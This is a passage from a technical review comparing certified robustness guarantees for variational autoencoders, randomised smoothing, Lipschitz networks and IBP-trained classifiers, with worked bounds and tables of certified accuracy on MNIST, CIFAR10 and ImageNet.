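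A margin from Camuto and colleagues' formula does not apply to mean decoding. In the example with the bad band, the formula certifies a margin of 1.82 for noisy codes at π = 0.5, but mean decoding fails at a perturbation of size 0.5. Smoothing also loses its guarantee under mean decoding, because that guarantee covers the aggregated output.

One can also drop the noise during training and penalise a steep decoder directly. *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (2019) proposes this on the grounds that noise injection is a key reason why a VAE's decoder is smooth. Kumar and Poole trained models on face photographs with a deterministic approximation of the β-VAE objective and generated samples of similar quality to a β-VAE's, but this comparison does not test robustness. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) instead uses adversarial training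 to make the code space smoother, and reports better robustness and generation quality. One of its plots shows that the codes for images with added Gaussian noise cluster more tightly, which is evidence about random changes rather than worst-case ones.

Barrett and colleagues keep sampling at use because it may protect a downstream task. Tests on other random defences give limited support for this. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, made three defences deterministic by reusing the same noise for every prediction, then attacked both versions on CIFAR10:

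- For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each prediction combined about five noisy copies.
- For a defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, the results were nearly identical.
- For DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns matched fresh noise.

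Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the deterministic parts of the defences. The first two results support this well. In DiffPure, changing the noise clearly made the attack less successful, but we can't tell whether the change removed weaknesses or only made them harder to find.

Däubener and Fischer suggest that the number of draws per prediction mattered so little in their classifiers because two effects roughly cancelled. Using fewer draws left the attack less well aligned with the direction that would harm the prediction most, but it also made the prediction's gradient larger. Using a single draw, as a VAE normally does, was the exception and reduced both robustness and ordinary accuracy.

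### When the attacker can try again

An attacker also gets another chance with every attempt, because each one samples fresh noise. If each reconstruction is acceptable with probability π, all N independent reconstructions are acceptable with probability π^N. Under a 95% guarantee, the chance of at least one failure can reach 51% after 14 draws and 64% after 20. Under a 99% guarantee, it can reach 18% after 20 draws and exceed 50% after 69. At π = 0.5, a failure within 20 draws is almost certain in the worst case.

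These limits also apply if the attacker changes the perturbation after each attempt, because the guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget and each draw is independent of earlier ones. The attacker needs a way to notice or benefit from a single success.

Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the effect without adversarial perturbations by repeatedly submitting the same test images to a smoothed classifier. The share of images it classified correctly on every attempt fell below the accuracy of the fixed-noise version, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies of the image.

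A designer who expects 20 attempts can ask for a higher π. To keep the total chance of failure at 5%, each draw must succeed with probability 0.9974. How much this costs depends on the proof:

- CIVET's box for a 32-coordinate code has to extend 3.9σ from the mean instead of 3.2σ when there is no attack. For 1,000 attempts it has to extend 4.8σ.
- In the earlier Lipschitz example, with a = b = 5, r = 8, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and ten coordinates, Barrett and colleagues' χ² margin falls from 0.147 to 0.111. Their Markov bound no longer certifies anything.

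Another option is to draw η once and reuse it for every input. With a fixed σ, the clean and attacked codes contain the same noise, which cancels when we compare them. Barrett and colleagues' criterion, applied to these two reconstructions, holds with certainty for perturbations up to r/(ab), or 0.32 in this example. An attacker gains nothing by repeating an attack, since the same input always gives the same output. But an unlucky draw affects an image permanently, and an attacker who learns η can design a perturbation for that draw. The Lipschitz guarantee still holds even then, but a 95% guarantee that assumes fresh noise does not.

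## Comparison with deterministic certified defences

A deterministic certificate holds with certainty rather than with some probability over noise or samples. Most research on such certificates concerns image classifiers. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and whose predicted label provably cannot change within the perturbation budget.

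The leading deterministic methods in 2026 use either networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant or networks trained with IBP. A separate verifier that splits the problem into cases usually certifies the IBP-trained networks.

### Lipschitz networks

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. If the function that computes the scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, and the winner leads by m, no perturbation smaller than

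m / (L·√2)

can change the label. The √2 allows for the winner's score falling while the runner-up's rises. With L = 1 and a lead of 1, the certified radius is 0.71.

Brau and colleagues stress that this certificate takes only one pass through the network. They also show why a large lead does not guarantee robustness if L is unknown. For one CIFAR10 image, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 that vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24.

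Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so designers use the product of the layers' constants instead, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains. That paper applies the approach to networks that label every pixel of an image, so deterministic certificates already exist for outputs as large as a VAE's.

The product is a good bound only if the layers are close to orthogonal, and training such layers used to take a lot of computation. Most earlier designs recalculate an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters during training, much as Barrett and colleagues do with Björck's algorithm. *LipNeXt* instead starts with an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each training step. An approximate formula for the rotation limits the extra work to at most five matrix multiplications, and a correction once per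 epoch removes the accumulated error.

The design also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some features by one position and preserve distances exactly. This made it possible to train a network with 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. The older Lipschitz networks in the paper's ImageNet comparison had at most 86 million.

### IBP training and case splitting

For ℓ∞ budgets, most of the best classifiers use IBP in training. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes, IBP gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class. If all these bounds are positive, the label cannot change.

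A verifier can prove more than IBP by considering cases. Take the small network that served earlier to explain IBP. Its inputs a and b lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output is a + b − h, where h is a − 2b with negative values replaced by zero. IBP gives an output interval from 0.1 to 0.9. There are two cases:

- If a − 2b is at most zero, h is zero and the output is a + b. Since b must be at least half of a, it is at least 0.2, and the output lies between 0.6 and 0.9.
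- If a − 2b is positive, the output is a + b − (a − 2b) = 3b, which lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

Together the cases give the true range, 0.3 to 0.9. But every ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially. Practical verifiers such as α,β-CROWN first calculate bounds for a whole group of cases and split the group only if the bounds are too loose to determine whether the network is robust.

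*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses this verifier with a training method called AD-CERT. A "teacher" network first trains on attacked images, without any certificate. A "student" network with the same architecture then trains on the loss

(1 − α)·KL(teacher's prediction for the clean image ‖ student's prediction for the attacked image) + α·(IBP loss)

On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the paper tested values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering α made the student more accurate on clean and attacked images. It also raised certified accuracy up to a point, after which certified accuracy fell sharply. The best setting therefore uses just enough IBP to make verification feasible. The verifier provides the proof, so the training loss doesn't have to be an upper bound on the worst case, and it isn't one.

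On CIFAR10 at a budget of 2/255, the teacher, which was trained without IBP, kept 72.4% accuracy under a strong collection of attacks, compared with 68.4% for the student. The verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, but it certified the student on 65.1% of the test set.

### Certified accuracies in 2026

The table gives results from both papers. The ℓ2 budgets of 0.14 and 0.42 are 36/255 and 108/255.

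| Data | Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | *LipNeXt* | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | *LipNeXt* | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | *LipNeXt*, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | *LipNeXt*, with generated images | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | *LipNeXt* | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | *LipNeXt* | 41.0% | 22.4% |
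| CIFAR10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |

SortNet is an older, specialised architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1. It still beats every ReLU network in the comparison at 8/255, but does much worse than the best ones at 2/255.

The generated images come from a diffusion model and enlarge the training set. They may not explain the whole improvement, because the network trained on them is also twice as large. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

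On CIFAR10, changing all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.43, almost the same as the larger ℓ2 budget in the table. A Lipschitz certificate at that radius would therefore also cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2/255. *LipNeXt* certifies 55.8% of images at nearly that radius, even with extra data, while AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The network trained for the ℓ∞ budget does better because it doesn't have to resist larger changes to a few pixels.

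Deterministic guarantees also depend on a correct implementation. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of GloRo, a program that certifies Lipschitz classifiers, uncovered flaws an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although a larger share had adversarial examples within that distance.

One possible cause of such errors is the power method, which estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. If it stops too early, the estimate is too low and the certified radius too large. Rounding errors are another risk, which VAEs share because their proofs also assume exact arithmetic.

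### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

The probability in a VAE certificate is over the random draw of the latent variable. When Xu and colleagues guarantee an error bound with 95% probability, up to 5% of the draws for a given attacked image may exceed it. These failures come from sampling when the VAE is used, so more computation during certification does not make them rarer.

Randomised smoothing's certificate is probabilistic only because the radius is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies of the image. With infinitely many copies it would be deterministic, as Brau and colleagues make explicit. Let p be the probability that the noisy image gets a certain label. As a function of the image, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the network is. One class's lead over another in Φ⁻¹(p) therefore shrinks at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the lead by 2/σ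 gives Cohen and colleagues' radius.

Sampling error can make the estimated radius too large for an image, and an attack might then succeed on that image every time. Taking more samples makes such an overestimate less likely but cannot change the 95% in a VAE certificate.

The same radius holds if another network processes the noisy image before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise. Like a VAE defence, the diffusion model is placed before the classifier, but the radius can be proved without assuming anything about the diffusion model.

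A poor denoiser still lowers accuracy. The denoised image differs from the clean one by σ times the error in the estimated noise, and this difference can make the classifier misclassify the image. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that most harms classification and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet.

A third kind of guarantee is probabilistic over the data. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of the sampling in randomised smoothing with a test that needs little compute, such as checking whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. A "false approval" occurs when the test accepts an input whose label an attack has changed. They use separate images to set the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future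 images are falsely approved.

The threshold has to leave room for the attack. Suppose the limit is 5%, the added noise has σ = 0.5 and the attacker's ℓ2 budget is 0.14. In one version of the method, the rate on noisy but unattacked images may be at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) = 0.027

because an attack could raise 2.7% to 5%. A correction for the limited number of calibration images makes the threshold slightly stricter still.

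With these settings on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images and took 2,000 network passes per image. The faster test accepted 56.1% and took 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label. Running the full procedure on the images it rejected raised the share to 72.4% and took an average of 829 passes per image.

The guarantee holds on average across images and may fail much more often for a particular class or type of image. It also assumes that the clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so an attacker who can choose which images to submit may cause more false approvals than the limit allows.

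The averages that Xu and colleagues report are not guarantees of this kind, because each is the mean of the error bounds for individual test images, and each image has a separate 95% guarantee. A new image may have a higher bound than the average.

Deterministic certificates avoid all three kinds of probability, but at present they certify fewer images. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing in Zargarbashi and colleagues' test had a certified accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 41.2% for *LipNeXt*. The networks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The gap is larger at a radius of 1, where the diffusion-based smoothing method in the earlier comparison reached 67.0% and *LipNeXt* reached 22.4%. However, the diffusion-based method took 36 minutes per image, while *LipNeXt* needs only a single pass.

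### The two VAE guarantees in common units

The VAE guarantees on MNIST use different norms, tolerances and probabilities. To compare them, we can express all the errors as ℓ2 distances. CIVET's average certified error of 0.0089 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 2.6.

| | Lipschitz theorem, constants of 5 | CIVET |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations covered | ℓ2 norm up to 0.22 | ℓ∞ norm up to 0.1 (ℓ2 norm up to 2.8) |
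| Guaranteed distance | 8 | About 2.6 |
| Measured between | Two random reconstructions, clean and attacked | The attacked reconstruction and the original image |
| Probability | 50% | 95% |
| Inputs covered | Every possible input | Each tested image, with its own bound |

Neither method covers all the perturbations that the other does, although CIVET's guarantee looks far stronger. The Lipschitz theorem covers a change of 0.2 to a single pixel, but CIVET does not. CIVET covers all perturbations with an ℓ2 norm up to 0.1, and the Lipschitz theorem covers all those with an ℓ∞ norm up to only 0.008.

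The distances also have different reference points. CIVET's 2.6 is measured from the image, so it includes the ordinary reconstruction error, which is about 1.5 for clean images. But it can be converted into a distance between two reconstructions. For an image whose bound equals the average, the clean and attacked reconstructions each lie within 2.6 of the image with probability at least 95%. Because the draws are independent, both lie within that distance with probability at least 0.95² ≈ 90%, and they are then at most 5.3 apart. For the same tolerance and probability, the published Lipschitz formulas with ‖σ‖ = 0.1 allow an ℓ2 perturbation of only about 0.05.

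Part of CIVET's advantage comes from its convolutional network. With the fully connected architecture that Barrett and colleagues used, CIVET's average certified error is 0.0230, which corresponds to a distance of 4.2 from the image. By the same conversion, two reconstructions are within 8.5 of each other with at least 90% probability. This bound is close to the Lipschitz theorem's tolerance of 8, but it holds with a higher probability and for mostly larger perturbations.

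Most of the remaining difference comes from the proofs. With constants of 5, the Lipschitz bound allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 to move the mean reconstruction by up to 25 × 2.8 = 70. The bound is useless here, because no two images of this size with pixel values between 0 and 1 are more than 28 apart. But Xu and colleagues trained Lipschitz VAEs, verified them image by image at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and obtained an average certified error of 0.0253, which corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 4.5.

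Unlike the certificates for Lipschitz classifiers, the Lipschitz theorem can guarantee a VAE's robustness before the VAE is trained or any input is seen. This is possible because the designer chooses the tolerance r in advance, whereas a Lipschitz classifier's radius depends on how far the top class's score exceeds the runner-up's on a given input. The advantage does not come from the latent noise, since an ordinary autoencoder with the same constants would also have it.

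### Deterministic tools inside the VAE proofs

Both VAE methods add a probability calculation to a deterministic bound. Barrett and colleagues use the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants as the bound, and Xu and colleagues use IBP. The resulting guarantees are loose both because these bounds are loose and because the probability calculations add further looseness.

CIVET can also benefit from improvements to deterministic methods, because its proof holds for any valid bound on the decoder. For example, one could train with IBP and then certify with a case-splitting verifier. This would probably gain little on the networks that Xu and colleagues trained, because the certified errors are already close to the errors that attacks caused.

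A larger gain might come from relying less on IBP during training. On CIFAR10 at 2/255, classifiers trained with IBP alone reach 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy, compared with 79.2% and 65.1% for AD-CERT. CIVET is closer to the older approach, since it adds the full IBP bound to the ordinary loss. Its SABR-based variant relies less on IBP but barely changed the certified error. Xu and colleagues also used IBP for certification, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

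However, training with tighter bounds may not help. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, classifiers trained with tighter linear bounds consistently do worse than those trained with IBP, possibly because the loss becomes harder to optimise. The more flexible support sets that Xu and colleagues suggest, such as zonotopes, might therefore be more useful for certifying a finished VAE than for training one.

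### The methods side by side

The table includes Camuto and colleagues' first-order margin for completeness, although it is an approximation and not a certificate.

| Method | What it certifies | Norm | Probability | When the guarantee is available | Cost per image | Largest data tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order VAE margin | Distance from the mean reconstruction | ℓ2 | Above 50% over the latent draw | After training, for each input | Encoder slopes and sampled reconstructions | CIFAR10 |
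| Lipschitz VAE, Barrett and colleagues | Distance between two random reconstructions | ℓ2 | Above a chosen π over the latent draw | Before training, if σ is fixed | None | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST |
| CIVET, Xu and colleagues | Error against the original image | ℓ∞ | 95% over the latent draw | After training, for each input | One IBP pass | CIFAR10 |
| Lipschitz classifier, *LipNeXt* | Label | ℓ2 | Certain | Constant before training, radius for each input | One pass | ImageNet |
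| IBP training with case splitting, AD-CERT | Label | ℓ∞ | Certain | After training, for each input | A search that can be very long | TinyImageNet |
| Randomised smoothing | Label | ℓ2 | Typically 99.9% confidence over the samples | After training, for each input | 2,000 to 100,000 passes | ImageNet |
| Cheap test, Zargarbashi and colleagues | Label | ℓ2 | At most 5% false approvals, averaged over images | After calibration, for each input | 51 passes | ImageNet |

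The largest images in the VAE experiments are from CIFAR10 and have 3,072 values each. Classifiers have been certified on ImageNet, but their task is easier in one respect, because a classifier can ignore most of the image detail that a VAE has to reproduce.

### With or without the noise

If the only aim is a stable reconstruction, a noise-free Lipschitz autoencoder has a better guarantee than a VAE. In the running example with constants of 5 and r = 8, the bound r/(ab) covers perturbations up to 0.32 with certainty, compared with 0.22 at 50% probability for the published VAE formula. Repeated attempts also don't help an attacker against the noise-free autoencoder.

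Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard linear method, shows how large a noise-free margin can be. It projects an image onto a few perpendicular directions and rebuilds the image from the resulting numbers. A projection never lengthens a vector, so a perturbation moves the reconstruction by at most its own length. The Lipschitz bound therefore has ab = 1, and the margin for r = 8 is 8.

PCA's error against the original image is also easy to bound. The detail lost in the projection is perpendicular to anything the perturbation can add, so the squared errors add up. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an attack can raise the mean squared error by at most 0.1² = 0.01. CIVET's entire certified error on MNIST is 0.0089, so its guarantee here is better, despite its noise. Under the Lipschitz theorem, a VAE with ab = 25 has less than half of PCA's margin, so it is worth using only if its reconstructions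 are much more accurate.

Lower constants might be practical without noise. Barrett and colleagues found that constants below about 5 harmed reconstruction too much, but they tested VAEs with a standard Gaussian p(z). An autoencoder with neither noise nor a KL penalty can spread its codes as widely as reconstruction requires. Doubling all the codes doubles b and halves a, so only the product ab matters. Barrett and colleagues' experiments don't show how small this product could be.

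The main argument for noise is that a VAE can generate images from codes drawn from p(z), while a noise-free autoencoder can do so only after someone fits a distribution to its codes. Lipschitz constraints weaken this argument somewhat, since they spread a VAE's codes well beyond p(z) unless the KL penalty is stronger.

The other argument for VAEs is that they represent uncertainty. In an ordinary VAE, σ(x) is larger when the image leaves the code less certain, and repeated draws show which parts of the reconstruction are uncertain. Certification can remove this information. The Lipschitz margin for all inputs requires σ to be either limited or fixed, and a fixed σ contains no information about a particular image. CIVET lets σ vary, but its loss favours small values because they shrink the box of codes, so σ may no longer reflect the uncertainty in the code.

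Neither argument requires a random reconstruction. A designer can train with noise, then decode the mean code and report σ(x) separately. Decoding the mean code keeps both VAE guarantees. σ(x) can have a deterministic guarantee too, since it changes by at most cρ in a Lipschitz VAE and stays within known intervals in CIVET. The guarantee has to include a probability over the latent draw only if the application needs random outputs, for example to show several plausible versions of a damaged image.
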